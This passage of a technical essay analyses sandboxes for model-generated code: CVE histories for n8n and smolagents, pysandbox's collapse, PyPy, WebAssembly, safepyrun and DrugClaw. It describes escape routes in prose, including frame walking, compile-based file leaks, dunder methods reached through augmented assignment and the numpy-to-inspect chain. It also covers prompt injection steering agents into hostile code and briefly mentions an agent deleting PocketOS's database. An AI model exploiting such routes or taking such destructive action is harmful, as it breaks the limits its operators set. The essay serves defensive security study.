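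Some later expression faults lay in n8n's own supporting code. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-85169* describes a fault in the handler for `$fromAI`, a placeholder that lets a model fill in a field. The handler could return a live object belonging to the host, much as if `get_total` in the accounting example had returned the report. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86076* (2026) and *CVE-2026-86083* (2026) describe the two September faults. In the first, an expression could substitute its own definition for the function that was supposed to check it. In the second, an expression could alter a built-in that n8n later used to generate code. The filter shared objects with the code it inspected, so a program could tamper with the trusted base.

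The remaining Python records are too vague to classify. For example, GitLab's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026) describes the weakness only as improper input validation, which could cover almost any filter failure.

### Why each repair left other paths

Pillar Security, Cohen's company, reported an expression escape on December 21, 2025. The filter checked several ways of writing a property's name but missed one, and n8n added a check for it within two days. On December 24 Pillar found that a function call could also allow an escape, because the filter didn't examine names passed as arguments. Pillar then helped n8n write a broader repair.

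That repair, in version 2.4.0, did not end the escapes, although Cohen credits it with fixing the architectural problem. JFrog's `with` escape worked in every version before 2.4.5. The maintainers' advisory, reprinted in Corgea's *n8n Has Expression Escape Vulnerability Leading to RCE*, gives 2.5.2 as the repaired version for Pillar's own findings. Further expression escapes followed on February 25, described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-27577* (2026).

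The firm Security Joes likewise found the July escape while looking for a way around the February repair, according to The Hacker News' *n8n Sandbox Escape Lets Workflow Editors Run OS Commands* (2026). One step of the filter did nothing when the code used a certain short form of function. The attack also depended on a second gap, a property name passed as an argument. Both gaps closely resemble ones that Cohen had described publicly five months earlier, and according to Security Joes, n8n's tests covered neither.

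A repair removes one route to a forbidden object, and a test can confirm that the route is gone. But the limit holds only if no route to any forbidden object remains. To establish that, n8n's engineers would have to examine every construct the parser accepts and every object an expression can reach, and repeat the work whenever JavaScript, Python or their own helper functions changed. They can fix reported escapes one at a time without doing this.

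Replacing the whole component didn't end the series either. NVD's *CVE-2025-68668 Detail* lists switching to the native Python runner as one workaround for the Pyodide flaw, but all six later Python records concern that runner.

An allowlist of constructs would be more manageable, and n8n has since added something close to one for simple cases. According to n8n's *Expression engine*, a setting that is off by default lets n8n evaluate an expression directly if it uses only a fixed set of operations, such as reading a field or comparing two values. All other expressions go to the full engine.

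### The same fault in two places

n8n runs Code node programs in a task runner, a process separate from the main service. n8n's *Set up task runners* describes two modes. In internal mode, n8n starts the runner on the same machine under the same user account. In external mode, the runner has its own container. The Python filter is the same in both, so the advisories show what outer isolation changes once the filter has failed.

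In internal mode, CVE-2026-0863 lets an attacker take over n8n completely. In external mode, the attacker's code runs inside the runner's container, and Nehorai notes that the attacker would need another exploit to get out. The maintainers recommend a lower severity rating for CVE-2026-25115 in external mode, according to the advisory text in Corgea's *n8n has a Python sandbox escape*.

An escape can still do harm inside a container. According to NVD's entry for CVE-2026-27494, in external mode an attacker might read or affect other tasks on the same runner. If the payroll and marketing departments share a runner, a marketing workflow could expose payroll data without accessing the main service.

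The advisories for CVE-2026-42234 and CVE-2026-49444 mention only the runner's container. According to n8n's documentation, code that escapes in internal mode has the same access as n8n itself, including access to stored credentials. n8n describes internal mode as "insecure by design" and has deprecated it, but still lists it as the default, so escaped code gets this wider access unless an administrator changes the setting. For external mode, n8n's *Harden task runners* recommends further limits, including an unprivileged user account and a read-only file system.

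A severity score can hide the effect of the container. CVE-2026-0863 and CVE-2026-49444 can both score 8.5 on CVSS 3.1. JFrog's score for the first assumes a difficult attack that does severe damage of every kind. The score for the second reflects an easy attack that exposes data but can alter little of it and cannot interrupt service.

For expressions, administrators had no equivalent choice, because the engine ran inside the main service. An escape there could expose the key that protects every stored credential. Cohen also reached that key on n8n's own cloud service. The container there had no administrator rights and blocked one common route to the cloud provider, but it couldn't protect anything the n8n process could read.

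n8n has now changed this arrangement. Since version 2.35.0 its server has by default run expressions in a V8 isolate, a separate instance of the JavaScript engine with its own objects and memory limit. The September fault involving a shared built-in didn't affect the isolated engine. But the boundary has leaked at least once. According to GitLab's *GHSA-hx4h-vr3m-45vh* (2026), an expression could obtain a built-in object from the main process and corrupt it. The stated result was a denial of service, which is serious but much less so than running commands on the server. The workflow editor, which previews expressions in the user's browser, still uses the old engine by default.

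### What the filter is still good for

Most generated code isn't an attack, and the filter handles ordinary mistakes well. If a model writes a Python program that imports a file library to save a temporary copy of some data, n8n rejects the import before the program runs, and the model or the user can see from the error what to change. In a container, the same program might run halfway and then fail with a less helpful message about a missing directory. The known escapes also depend on combinations of unusual features that a model is unlikely to produce by accident.

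The attacks in both tables also required an account, and nearly all required permission to create or edit workflows. A company that gives this permission to three trusted engineers faces much less risk than one that lets anyone sign up. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical and High Severity n8n Sandbox Flaws Allow RCE* points out that organizations often grant it to ordinary users. Account holders may also run code they didn't write. Cohen warns that people import workflow templates from public collections, and a template can contain a hostile expression.

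Another vulnerability, CVE-2026-27493, let someone without an account submit text through a web form that n8n then evaluated as an expression, provided the workflow had an unlikely configuration. The maintainers rated it high instead of critical, partly because, as GitLab records, an attacker would need a separate sandbox escape to run commands on the server. The filter therefore served as a second barrier. However, n8n disclosed expression escapes in the same bulletin, so an attacker could in principle have combined one with this flaw on an unpatched server.

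### What a count of vulnerabilities can show

The two tables don't give a failure rate because they don't include the number of attempts. Sixteen escapes found in twenty tries would produce the same tables as sixteen found in a million. The tables also count records, which don't match flaws one to one. CVE-2026-25049, for example, covers both of Pillar's December findings.

The number of records also depends on how hard people looked. Pillar found two escapes in four days after studying the filter, and Security Joes found another by starting from an earlier repair. Each published escape gives the next researcher a description of the filter and a hint about where to look. A competing product with no records might be safer or just less popular. The lack of an obvious new escape since September is likewise weak evidence that the old expression filter is now sound, because researchers have less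 reason to attack an engine that n8n plans to remove.

The tables also don't show how often criminals used the flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA noted in January that a working demonstration existed for CVE-2026-0863, but a demonstration doesn't show that anyone attacked a real company. On November 4, a public forecasting model put the chance of exploitation over the following 30 days at about 9%. Security Joes had seen no exploitation of the July flaw when it wrote its report.

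The records are much better evidence on the narrower question of whether a program could reach something forbidden in a given version, because one working escape proves that it could, however many attempts came before it. The filter missed related forms in December, January and July, which suggests that the early failures weren't isolated slips. n8n's engineers seem to have drawn a similar conclusion, because they kept patching the expression filter while moving the server's default to an isolated engine.

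## pysandbox: removing built-ins from ordinary Python

n8n's Python filter removes forbidden built-ins and then runs the program in an otherwise ordinary interpreter. Python's own developers once shipped something similar, but they disabled it in 2003. Victor Stinner, a contributor to Python, tried again in 2010 with a tool called pysandbox. Three years later, Stinner (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, announced that the design could not work. People wrote the programs in this history, not language models, but an interpreter runs a program the same way whoever wrote it.

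### rexec, Bastion and safelite.py

Early versions of Python came with two modules for running untrusted code. The rexec module ran a program with a reduced set of built-ins, and Bastion wrapped an object so that the program could use only approved parts of it. Python's *Restricted Execution* explains that trusted code, called a supervisor, set up a "padded cell" for each program and chose what went into it. The supervisor could, for example, replace `open` with a read-only version. Python also hid certain attributes from any code that ran with nonstandard built-ins. Grail, a web browser written in Python, used rexec to run small programs from web pages. The documentation for rexec, Python's *rexec*, warned of known vulnerabilities and suggested separate processes for anyone who needed real security.

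In January 2003 Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, announced that he would disable the rexec and Bastion modules. In *Deleting rexec.py and Bastion.py*, van Rossum (2003) wrote that the security holes had become much bigger with Python 2.2 and that the developers did not have the resources to fix them. Python 2.2 had redesigned classes so that built-in types worked much like classes a programmer had written. Ka-Ping Yee gave an example of the danger in *Capabilities*, an exchange with van Rossum (2003). A program that holds one open file can get the file's type and use it to open any other file.

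Yee thought Python needed only two changes to support capabilities. Programs would have to stop looking inside objects, and the global table of modules would have to be removed. Ben Laurie replied that this described rexec.

In February 2009 a programmer known as Tav tried a smaller design, safelite.py, which gave a program a few functions and hid the attributes that exposed their internals. In *Challenge*, Tav (2009) gave people a function for reading files and invited them to find a way to write a file. Stinner succeeded within 45 minutes, using a built-in that Tav had left available. Tav posted a repaired version the same afternoon, and more attacks followed.

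In *Capabilities for Python?* (2009), a post on his blog Neopythonic, Van Rossum wrote that the restrictions on attributes had held up so far but the supervisor had not. When trusted code does something ordinary with an object, such as converting it to another type, Python may call a method that the object's class defines. A hostile program could therefore supply an object that made the supervisor run a built-in with the supervisor's permissions. Van Rossum thought that Tav's toy supervisor might become secure after enough repairs, but he did not expect a supervisor with a realistic set of features to become secure even in decades.

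### How pysandbox worked

Stinner built on Tav's ideas and released pysandbox 1.0 in June 2010. *Sandboxing Python* (Stinner 2012) lists its protections. The program started in an empty namespace (the table of names that code can use). pysandbox added only the built-ins on an allowlist, replaced `open` and the import function with restricted versions, and tried to make the table of built-ins read-only. It wrapped any object the host passed in with a proxy that let the program read the object but not change it. It also wrapped the results of function calls, much like the membrane Miller describes.

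Pysandbox used an allowlist for built-ins and a blocklist for attributes (Stinner 2011, *Python jails*). By March 2012 it hid nine attributes of functions, classes and other internal objects, along with eight dictionary methods. If Stinner forgot to list a built-in, programs couldn't use it and somebody would complain, whereas an attribute he forgot stayed available, and an attacker would be the first to notice.

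Stinner never expected pysandbox alone to protect the operating system's resources. Before its first release, he wrote in *Challenge* (Stinner, 2010) that a foolproof sandbox had to sit between the Python process and the operating system. He meant pysandbox mainly to control which Python objects a program could use, because those objects aren't visible to the operating system.

### Why removing a name leaves a path

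Most people run Python on CPython, the standard implementation, which is written in C. In CPython every value, even a number, is an object, and every object links to its class. Classes link to related classes, including some that the host may have loaded for its own use.

A function also links to the global names of the module that defined it, and it may hold variables from the code that created it. CPython lets a program read both. If `get_total` in the accounting example is an ordinary Python function that holds the report, a program can take the report out of it. Ivan Krstić gave a similar example in a discussion that van Rossum (2009) started about reviving restricted execution. His function returned only a fingerprint of a password, but without Tav's changes a program could extract the password itself.

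Even a function call creates an object, called a frame, which holds the function's variables and links to the caller's frame. When an error occurs, CPython attaches a record of these frames to the exception so that a programmer can trace the problem. If the host started the generated program inside its own process, the chain of frames includes the host's frames and their variables.

Python's designers exposed all this on purpose. *Securing Python*, a design document by core developer Brett Cannon, describes Python's general philosophy of exposing anything a programmer might find useful. Cannon lists three requirements for object capabilities: references that nobody can forge, private storage for each object, and no changeable state shared across the boundary. Python meets only the first, so deleting the name `open` has the same weakness as deleting the global name `close` in the accounting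 example.

### Three years of repairs

A chat bot on a French Python channel ran people's code in pysandbox, and its users were mostly hackers trying to escape the sandbox. The following record of what they and others found comes from Stinner's account. The dates are approximate because he mostly gives intervals.

| Found | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | A program could change the table of built-ins and so tamper with pysandbox's own functions | Block common ways of changing a dictionary |
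| Soon after | Another dictionary method could make the same change | Block that method |
| April 2011 | The time limit didn't stop long-running functions written in C | Remove the time limit |
| April 2011 | A class attribute could trigger a bug that crashed CPython | Block the attribute, except on Python 2.5 |
| April 2011 | Programs could read and change functions' default values, though nobody had used this to escape | Block access to them |
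| Fall 2013 | A built-in disclosed the contents of files through an error message | Block the built-in by default |
| Fall 2013 | An error led back to the host's callers and their global names | Block three more attributes |

The first two repairs resemble n8n's. Stinner blocked the usual ways to change the table, and an attacker found a less common one. Stinner wanted to replace the table with a type that no program could change, but CPython required an ordinary dictionary there. He proposed adding a read-only dictionary to Python as a step toward including pysandbox in CPython. When he gave up on the project, he recalled that Python's developers had rejected the proposal.

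In the last escape, a program caused an error, followed the links between frames back to the host and read the host's global names. Twelve years later, n8n's filter also failed to account for objects that Python attaches to errors.

### The built-in that disclosed files

The other 2013 fault involved the built-in `compile`, which translates program text into a form that the interpreter can run, without running it. Although `compile` doesn't look like a way to reach a file, the README of an early version of *pysandbox* listed it among the built-ins denied by default. In March 2012, Stinner announced in *pysandbox 1.5 released* that the new version allowed it.

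The following year, participants in a security challenge broke pysandbox twice in less than a day. One of their attacks exploited the way CPython reports syntax errors. CPython tries to show the line of source code that caused the error, and it may read that line from a file on disk. A program could make the error report show a line from an unrelated file. By repeating this, it could read any file that the process could read, line by line.

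CPython read the file itself, using the permissions of the whole process. pysandbox had successfully blocked `open` and the type that creates file objects, but the program never called `open` or held a reference to a file. Like the `cp` command in Miller and Shapiro's example, `compile` relies on ambient authority.

The program's reachable set contained no file object, but the limit also depended on what permitted functions returned, as with `get_total` in the accounting example. To rule out a leak through `compile`, Stinner would have had to know everything it might do, including what it does when it fails. The host's engineers wrote `get_total` and can read it in a minute, but CPython's built-ins were written by other people, who had no reason to keep secrets from the program calling them.

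Stinner blocked `compile` by default in version 1.5.1. Stopping CPython from showing source lines in error reports would have been a more thorough fix, but he considered that unacceptable. He took the leak as proof that "it is not possible to put a sandbox in CPython".

"Proof" is too strong for a single case. A stricter allowlist would have prevented the leak, as one did until 2012. But writing a strict enough list requires judging each built-in correctly, and a built-in's name and purpose are a poor guide to whether it is safe. Stinner knew CPython's internals well and had once blocked this function, but he later decided it was safe. Few people who write allowlists for generated code will know the interpreter as well as he did.

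The leak gave only read access, but that is enough to steal any passwords and access tokens that the host keeps in files.

### Stinner's three arguments

Stinner mainly argues that Python has too much reflection. Attackers exploited the table of built-ins, warnings, error handling, syntax errors and hand-made bytecode (the instructions that CPython runs). Each needed its own protection, and one gap in these protections was enough to defeat them all.

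Stinner also argues that the trusted base, meaning all the code that a security limit depends on, is too large. Someone should audit all of it, so it should be as small as possible. pysandbox depended on the core of CPython, where two of the main directories alone contained more than 126,000 lines of C. Shortening the list of built-ins doesn't help much. When another programmer proposed this, Stinner (2016), in *Challenge*, counted about 20,000 lines of code implementing ordinary text strings. Within a few minutes, he also found that code could use text formatting to look inside an object. This wasn't a full escape, but a decade later n8n's filter had a more serious fault involving text formatting.

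The line count overstates the problem in one way, because most of that code never touches a file or a network connection. In C, however, a memory error in harmless-looking code may let an attacker take over the process. Python's developers disagreed about how much CPython's known crashes mattered. Van Rossum argued in 2009 that most of the demonstrated crashes stopped the process at once, leaving an attacker nothing to exploit. Nick Coghlan, another core developer, wrote in a 2013 message that developers should treat any such crash as a vulnerability that someone could eventually exploit. Fijalkowski (2013) replied to that message in *The pysandbox project is broken*.

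Stinner also argued that the protections made pysandbox useless in practice. It couldn't wrap every kind of object, so hosts had trouble giving programs anything to work on. Users couldn't switch off a protection that got in their way, because the sandbox needed all of them. He concluded that pysandbox was no good for anything more complex than evaluating `1+(2*3)`. This seems exaggerated. One of his examples is that programs couldn't delete a dictionary entry in the usual way, but pysandbox's final README lists this as allowed. The README also shows a program printing a list that the host had passed in.

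### Is the problem Python or CPython?

After Stinner's announcement, Glenn Linderman asked whether the trouble came from the language or from its implementation. A new implementation could fix only problems caused by the old one. Stinner had called the problem "very specific to CPython internals" in a message that Coghlan (2013) quotes in the same discussion. That description fits some of his arguments but not the main one.

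Reflection is mostly a property of the Python language. Any implementation that runs ordinary Python programs has to provide most of the same links between objects, because libraries use them. Some reflection, such as access to CPython's bytecode, is specific to CPython. But CPython also has an advantage. Cannon points out that objects written in C can have private storage, unlike objects written in Python, so a host could hide the report behind a `get_total` written in C.

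Four of the problems are with CPython: the size of the trusted base, the crashes, the time limit that did not interrupt C functions, and the rule that the built-ins had to be in an ordinary dictionary. Stinner himself removed that rule in CPython 3.3. The `compile` leak is partly a problem with the Python language and partly with CPython. Python includes the function and programmers expect helpful errors, but another implementation could fetch the source line in a way that the host controls.

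The complaint about usefulness has more than one cause. pysandbox blocked the dictionary methods because of CPython's rule. Van Rossum had raised a broader concern in 2009. He argued that much of knowing Python is knowing its standard library, and that many of the library's modules depend on features a secure subset would remove. Language models learned from code that uses the same library, so their programs would probably run into the same gaps.

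Josiah Carlson, whose message Coghlan also quotes, thought Stinner's approach of removing features from a complete Python was a game of whack-a-mole, and that it would be better to define what was safe and expose only that. Greg Ewing had made a similar point about Tav's work, arguing that a capability system should start with objects that can do nothing, whereas Python's objects start out able to do almost everything. Carlson warned that exposing only safe features more or less means writing a new Python runtime. Developers have since built evaluators on top of CPython and written new interpreters from scratch.

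pysandbox's failure is therefore weak evidence against restricted interpreters in general. It is strong evidence against making one by subtraction from CPython. Coghlan was more pessimistic than that, noting that sandboxing inside a process is hard even for JavaScript, Java and Lua, whose designers had it in mind from the start.

### Putting all of Python inside the limit

Stinner recommended running Python inside a sandbox instead of building a sandbox inside Python. Linux's seccomp feature, for example, can restrict the requests a process makes to the operating system. Coghlan wrote that Python's developers had long given this kind of advice.

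PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python, took the idea further with a design that uses two processes. The untrusted program runs in a special build of PyPy that has no direct access to files or the network. Whenever the interpreter would normally ask the operating system for something, it does this instead:

1. It writes the name of the operation and its arguments to an output channel, and waits.
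2. A trusted controller in another process reads the request and decides whether to allow it.
3. The controller performs the operation, refuses it or substitutes something else, and sends back the result.

If a program asks to open a file, the controller can look up the path in a virtual file system and return a made-up number as the file's handle. The program can then read the virtual file but cannot refer to a real one. The controller can also limit memory and running time.

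PyPy leaves reflection in place. A program may be able to reach every object in its own process by following links, but the host's objects are in a different process. The frame escape would fail because the host is not among the program's callers. If an error report tried to read a source file, the request would go to the controller like any other.

The trusted base is smaller, but it still includes the generators that produce PyPy's C code. PyPy's developers say that this code can't crash in exploitable ways as long as the generators are correct. Fijalkowski, who works on PyPy, said the sandbox provided both "a full python and security". This overstated its completeness, since the documentation says that most built-in modules are not enabled. The same documentation now calls this version old and unmaintained, and says that a replacement is in progress.

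Someone must also write the controller's rules. Coghlan (2014), in *Reviving restricted mode?*, observed that denying everything is relatively easy but relatively useless. Allowing only some activities is difficult because a program can often turn one kind of access into another. In the accounting example, the host could no longer hand over a live object directly. It would keep the report in its own process and answer requests for the total. When Stinner began moving pysandbox's programs into a separate process, he found whole objects very hard to share because they had to be converted into data first.

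Isolation also doesn't guarantee that programmers keep the features they want. Google's App Engine, a hosting service, ran ordinary Python behind several outer barriers. Stinner tried it in 2011 and found it secure and powerful, with nearly all modules available. But Van Rossum, who worked on it, reported that almost every restriction had caused serious problems for some users.

A newer way to isolate the whole interpreter is WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs that run in a virtual machine, often inside a web browser. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* describes an application in which a language model writes Python to draw charts. The simplest design runs that code on the application's server, but a prompt injection could then compromise the server and affect other users. In NVIDIA's design, the server instead sends the user a web page containing the generated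 program and Pyodide, the version of CPython for WebAssembly that n8n once used. The program then runs in the user's browser and draws the chart there.

A malicious program may fail because a module it needs is missing. If it does run, the browser's sandbox keeps it away from the user's files, as it does with any other web page. NVIDIA says this approach needs fewer resources than a virtual machine and is more robust than regular expressions or restricted Python libraries.

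However, the protection depends on what surrounds Pyodide. n8n ran it on a server inside Node.js, where Python code could reach the host through the open bridge to JavaScript. In a browser, code that crosses a similar bridge reaches only JavaScript that the browser already confines. Even there, a program might be able to read or change whatever the page can, so the page shouldn't contain secrets the program doesn't need.

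Outer isolation can fail too. Coghlan noted in 2013 that people who build operating-system sandboxes assume attackers will eventually break them, so they plan for another barrier behind each one.

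## smolagents: a restricted evaluator that handles ordinary Python objects

In the discussion about pysandbox, Josiah Carlson advised Python's developers to define what was safe and expose only that. Hugging Face did roughly this in smolagents, its library for agents that act by writing Python. It wrote a new evaluator that performs only the operations its developers have defined. But the evaluator is itself written in Python and handles ordinary CPython objects, which have many of the links that pysandbox failed to block.

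### How the local executor runs a program

An agent built with smolagents works in steps. The model writes a short program, the library runs it, and the model sees the output before writing the next one. The library's local executor runs these programs in the user's own environment. According to Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, the reference for version 1.26.0, the executor keeps its variables between steps. An agent can therefore fetch a table in one program and add up a column in the next.

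Like STELP, the local executor parses each program and walks the syntax tree, using a separate function for each kind of node. A program can import only the modules on a list that the user controls. The executor also caps the number of operations, which stops endless loops, and newer versions add a time limit.

If the syntax tree contains an operation that the executor doesn't define, the program fails. This is an advantage over n8n's expression filter, which let through any construct it wasn't written to block. If Python added a new kind of statement, smolagents would reject it until someone wrote the code to run it.

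### Why new code doesn't remove old links

Suppose the accounting application gives a smolagents agent the `report` object, and the model writes `report.owner`. The executor recognizes this as reading an attribute and finds `report` in its own table of variables. It then uses CPython to look up `owner`, which returns another CPython object with all its usual links to other objects. CPython therefore determines which objects a program can reach through the kinds of expression the executor allows.

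We can picture the reachable objects as a graph, with a node for each object and a labeled edge for each attribute. Banning certain attribute names removes every edge with those labels. The restriction works only if every path from the starting objects to a forbidden one used at least one removed edge. Function calls add more edges, because a call can return an object that no attribute leads to. Building this graph for CPython alone would be a huge job, and each library that a program may import makes it larger.

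Hugging Face instead added checks one at a time. By April 2025, it had announced that the executor now inspected every value returned while a program runs. The executor allows simple values such as numbers, strings and lists, and blocks dangerous functions and modules, such as those that start other programs. This check applies to the object itself, so code can't get around it with aliases or computed names. But it is still a blocklist, so it misses any dangerous object that nobody listed.

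In August 2025, Hugging Face announced that smolagents 1.21.0 blocked "dunder" calls, which are calls to methods whose names begin and end with a double underscore. Python reserves such names for its own use. Many of the attributes that give access to the interpreter's internals have names of this form.

All these checks are part of the trusted base. The local executor's source file was more than 1,680 lines long by version 1.26.0, whereas Roucher (2026), in *smolagents 1.25.0*, puts the library's entire agent logic at about 1,000 lines. The evaluator is still tiny compared with CPython, but CPython remains in the trusted base, so the limit depends on both and on every permitted library.

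### The public records

Four records concern the local executor. The release dates come from piwheels' *smolagents*, a package index that also lists each version.

| Record | Published | Class of fault | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-5120 | July 27, 2025 | Permitted modules and functions led to the host | Fixed in 1.17.0 (May 27, 2025) |
| CVE-2025-9959 | Sept 3, 2025 | Incomplete check on double-underscore attributes | Fixed in 1.21.0 (Aug 7, 2025) |
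| CVE-2026-2654 | Feb 18, 2026 | Requests to internal addresses through a network library | No fixed version |
| CVE-2026-4963 | March 27, 2026 | Incomplete fix of CVE-2025-9959 | Apparently still open in 1.26.0 (May 29, 2026) |

In CVE-2025-5120, a program could run arbitrary code on the host without importing a forbidden module. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* attributes the escape to modules and functions on the executor's allowlist, and notes that it worked despite checks before and during execution. The allowlist restricted which modules a program could import, but not everything it could reach through them.

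Two people reported escapes from the local executor on July 30, according to huntr's *huggingface / smolagents* page, which lists reports submitted for rewards. Both reports are labeled "duplicate", so somebody had already found the same faults. One title describes an agent that runs code after searching the internet, which is a case of prompt injection.

OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) also lists prompt injection as a condition, because the attacker has to trick the agent into writing the malicious program. The fault was an incomplete check on double-underscore attributes, and it affected every version before 1.21.0. The need for prompt injection makes the attack less direct but doesn't make the evaluator stronger. A tampered-with model could presumably write the same program without being tricked.

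The repair missed some routes. NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* locates the remaining fault in the functions that handle calls, `with` blocks and augmented assignments such as `x += 1`. All three constructs can make CPython run a double-underscore method whose name doesn't appear in the program. For example, `+=` may run a method that the object's class defines for addition. That could be why checking attribute names was not enough, although the record doesn't give this much detail.

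n8n's repairs left similar gaps. The prospects for a complete repair seem somewhat better here, because smolagents has a fixed number of functions for its engineers to review. They could send every attribute access through one shared check. However, methods that CPython runs by itself would bypass that check, so the engineers would also need to know when each operation triggers one.

Hugging Face did not respond to the person who reported CVE-2026-4963, according to NVD, and a working exploit is public. Snyk's *smolagents@1.26.0* still lists a code injection vulnerability through the local executor, probably CVE-2026-4963. Version 1.26.0 was the newest release listed on piwheels.

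The severity scores for this fault vary even more than those for n8n's. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives 2.1 on version 4 of the CVSS scale and 6.3 on version 3. Tenable's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026), updated on October 26, gives 10 on version 3. The 10 is based on complete damage that extends beyond the vulnerable component, which better describes what arbitrary code can do when the executor shares a process with something valuable. If smolagents runs inside a disposable container, the lower scores may be more accurate.

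### When the program uses what the user allowed

CVE-2026-2654 differs from the other three. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2654* (2026) classifies it as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests that the attacker couldn't send directly. A typical target is an administration page that only machines on a company's network can open. In smolagents, the program sends these requests with `requests`, a popular Python library for fetching web pages.

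The request forgery is misuse of a permitted library, not an escape, because the program can import `requests` only if the user has put it on the list of allowed imports. Hugging Face's example of a program that fills a disk with pictures is the same kind of misuse. Snyk lists no fixed version for the request forgery, and it isn't obvious how the evaluator could prevent it without refusing all network libraries.

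The harm can still be serious. A user who allows `requests` probably wants the agent to read public web pages, not explore the company's internal network, but the import list can't allow one without the other. Once the program has the library, it can send requests to any server the machine can reach, which is a form of ambient authority.

*Autonomous AI Agents*, by the security consultancy NCC Group, recommends adding no imports and limiting generated Python to arithmetic, logic and text processing, with tool calls for everything else. If an agent needs web pages, the host's engineers should write a specific tool for fetching them, with its own constraints. The tool could refuse internal addresses, for example, much as `get_total` returns a number without exposing the report. But engineers then have to write a tool for each need, which gives up some of the flexibility that made generated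 code attractive.

GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Smolagents package* lists escapes from the evaluator, the request forgery, and a fault in a web-browsing component that let an attacker manipulate a search within a page. Only the escapes are evidence about whether the evaluator can limit what a program can reach, so a simple count of the advisories would mix relevant and irrelevant cases.

### What an allowed library brings with it

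A user who allows a library only for its arithmetic might give the program access to far more. This happened at Agenta, an open-source platform for developing and testing applications built on language models. Agenta lets users write evaluators, short programs that score a model's answers. These programs ran on Agenta's server, inside the process that handled user requests. People supplied the code, but a model could have written it.

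Agenta confined the programs with RestrictedPython, an established tool that rewrites a program so that it calls a checking function before reading an attribute, fetching an item or looping over a collection. The host's engineers supply these functions and decide what they permit. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27952* (2026), Agenta wrongly put numpy, the standard Python library for numerical work, on its list of safe packages, which let anyone with an account run arbitrary code on the server.

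numpy itself had no bug. Part of the library uses Python's tools for inspecting objects, and in Python a module keeps what it imports as attributes that other code can read. A program could therefore go from numpy to the inspection tools, from there to the table of all loaded modules, and then to functions that run commands on the operating system.

Allowing an import gives the program another starting object and everything reachable from it. The first names on this route have no double underscores, so a rule against double-underscore names, like the one in smolagents 1.21.0, would not have blocked those steps. A check on returned values might have blocked them, but only if its list included the inspection tools or whatever the program reached next.

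According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-27952*, Agenta removed numpy from the allowlist in version 0.48.1. This closed the route but also took away a library that is useful for scoring answers. A less drastic repair would have been to offer only a few numerical functions and hide their links back to numpy's modules. From version 0.60, Agenta replaced the RestrictedPython sandbox with a different way of running the code.

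An engineer could check numpy today and find every such link, but the next release might add another. Library maintainers add imports routinely and have no reason to treat them as security decisions. A list of permitted libraries should therefore specify versions, and somebody should review it at each update, though I doubt many teams do this.

### What Hugging Face claims for the executor

Hugging Face's description of the local executor has become more cautious. In early 2025, the company presented it as an interpreter designed for security and reported using it for many purposes without seeing any damage. Those uses involved ordinary programs from models the company had chosen, so they are little evidence of how the executor handles attacks. The post on checking returned values warned that local execution is never completely safe. By version 1.26.0, the reference described the executor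 as "not a security sandbox".

Under the current wording, smolagents does not promise that code cannot escape the executor, though NVD described CVE-2025-5120 as undermining the library's "core security boundary". Both descriptions are understandable. The executor restricts imports, blocks dangerous functions and receives security patches, so it looks like a boundary, and an engineer who adopted it in early 2025 could easily have relied on it as one.

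For untrusted code, Hugging Face recommends a remote executor, which runs the program in a separate environment. The options in version 1.26.0 are Docker containers and three commercial services, Blaxel, E2B and Modal. The Docker container runs on the same computer by default, so "remote" can be a little misleading.

The early tutorial's claim that a program run in E2B could not affect the local environment was too strong, because the program's results still have to return to the host. One way to send Python objects between processes is pickle, a format that can run code when loaded. If the host loads pickled results, a program confined to a container could use them to run code outside it. GitLab's list includes a 2025 fault of this general class in the remote executor, where unchecked pickle data led to code execution.

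Version 1.26.0 therefore defaults to JSON, a text format that carries only plain data such as numbers, strings and lists. The executor raises an error if an object can't be converted. Users can still turn pickle on, but Hugging Face advises this only if they fully trust the environment that runs the code. With JSON, as with pysandbox's move to a separate process, the host can't hand over a live `report` object.

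### safepyrun: protection against clumsy programs

Jeremy Howard's safepyrun runs a model's code in the user's own Python process, which keeps live objects available. It isn't designed to stop code written with hostile intent. In *safepyrun 0.2.11*, Howard (2026) says it is intended for a "well-meaning but occasionally clumsy" model, which might misunderstand a request or add a cleanup step that deletes the wrong directory. Howard argues that a container is awkward for this kind of work because the user has to recreate the task's files and libraries inside it.

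*safepyrun* describes an earlier design that used RestrictedPython, as Agenta did, but checked every function call against an allowlist, so allowing one numpy function did not allow the others. The default list was broad, however, and included Python's inspection module and pickle. A model making careless mistakes is unlikely to do damage with either, but a hostile author probably could.

Version 0.2.11 of safepyrun, released in November 2026, instead checks the operations that code attempts as it runs. CPython raises an "audit event" when a program performs certain sensitive operations, such as writing to a file, starting another program or opening a network connection. safepyrun blocks the operation unless it is a write to an approved directory or happens while a function that the user has marked as trusted is running. A separate check on the syntax tree rejects function and class definitions,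 a few imports, and calls to `exec`, `eval` and `compile`.

This spares the user from having to register every harmless function. It also catches mistakes regardless of how the program reaches them. If a program follows links through a library to a function that deletes files, the deletion still raises an event. But the checker and the program share a process, so a hostile program might interfere with the checker, as happened with n8n's sanitizer. Howard says that sandboxing inside a process won't stop a determined adversary.

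Prompt injection falls between a clumsy model and a determined adversary, because a well-meaning model that reads a malicious web page may write a program the attacker wants. safepyrun lets programs read any file the user can read, so the program could return a password to the model, which might then send it somewhere with another tool. The earlier version also allowed web requests by default, so one program could read a secret and send it away. Blocking network access by default is therefore a substantial improvement, even though the stated aim has not changed.

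Much also depends on what the user marks as trusted. An agent deleted PocketOS's database with one request to a cloud provider. safepyrun would block such a request by default, but not if the company had trusted the whole package used to contact that provider. Users can attach a rule that checks the arguments to a particular function, which is safer for anything that can delete data.

### DrugClaw: a small language for one kind of task

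DrugClaw, a research system that answers questions about medicines, restricts the task more than the other designs do. It draws on 57 data sources, including drug labels and reports of side effects. For each part of a question, a model writes a short program to query one of these sources. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, limit the programs in several ways:

- The syntax check rejects `while` loops, `with` blocks, classes, lambda functions and several other constructs.
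- Programs can import only four standard modules, for JSON, mathematics, text patterns and statistics.
- They can use only a short list of built-ins, such as `len`, `sorted` and `print`.
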